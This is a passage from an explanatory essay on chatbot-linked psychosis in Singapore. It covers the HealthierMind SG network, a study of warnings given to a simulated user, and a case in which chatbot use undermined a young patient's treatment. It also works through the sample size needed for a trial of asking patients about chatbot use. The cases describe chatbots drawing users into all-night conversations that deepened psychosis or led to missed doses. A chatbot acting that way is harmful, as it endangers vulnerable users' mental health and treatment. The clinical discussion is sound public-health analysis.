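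In October 2026, the government announced a new network called HealthierMind SG. Young people with milder conditions may soon be able to go directly to community organisations instead of hospitals such as IMH, according to *Singapore to bring community mental health services under new HealthierMind SG network* (Wong, 2026). This could free specialists to see patients with psychosis sooner. But early psychosis often looks like anxiety, so community staff will need to recognise when a young person's worries are turning into fixed beliefs.

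The evidence for warnings is mixed. A warning only partly protected the simulated user in the study by Chandra and colleagues. The American woman who searched for her dead brother knew far more about language models than she could have learned from an info card, and she still became psychotic. Education seems more promising as part of treatment. The 19-year-old who skipped his tablets improved after treatment that included education, although the injections may explain his recovery.

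His case is also the best argument for routinely asking patients about chatbots, because his doctors learned about his chatbot use only after his treatment had begun to fail. HealthHub says the usual interview for psychosis covers medical and family history, current symptoms and daily life, and a question about chatbots would add perhaps a minute.

It would be hard to prove that asking patients about chatbot use prevents relapses. Suppose 30% of patients relapse within a year, and one in 20 uses a chatbot in a way that affects treatment. If asking halved the relapse rate in that group from 40% to 20%, the overall rate would fall only one percentage point, to 29%. A trial would need more than 60,000 patients to detect that reliably. IMH could more realistically test whether routine questions help doctors find missed doses and all-night conversations earlier, which would need far fewer patients.
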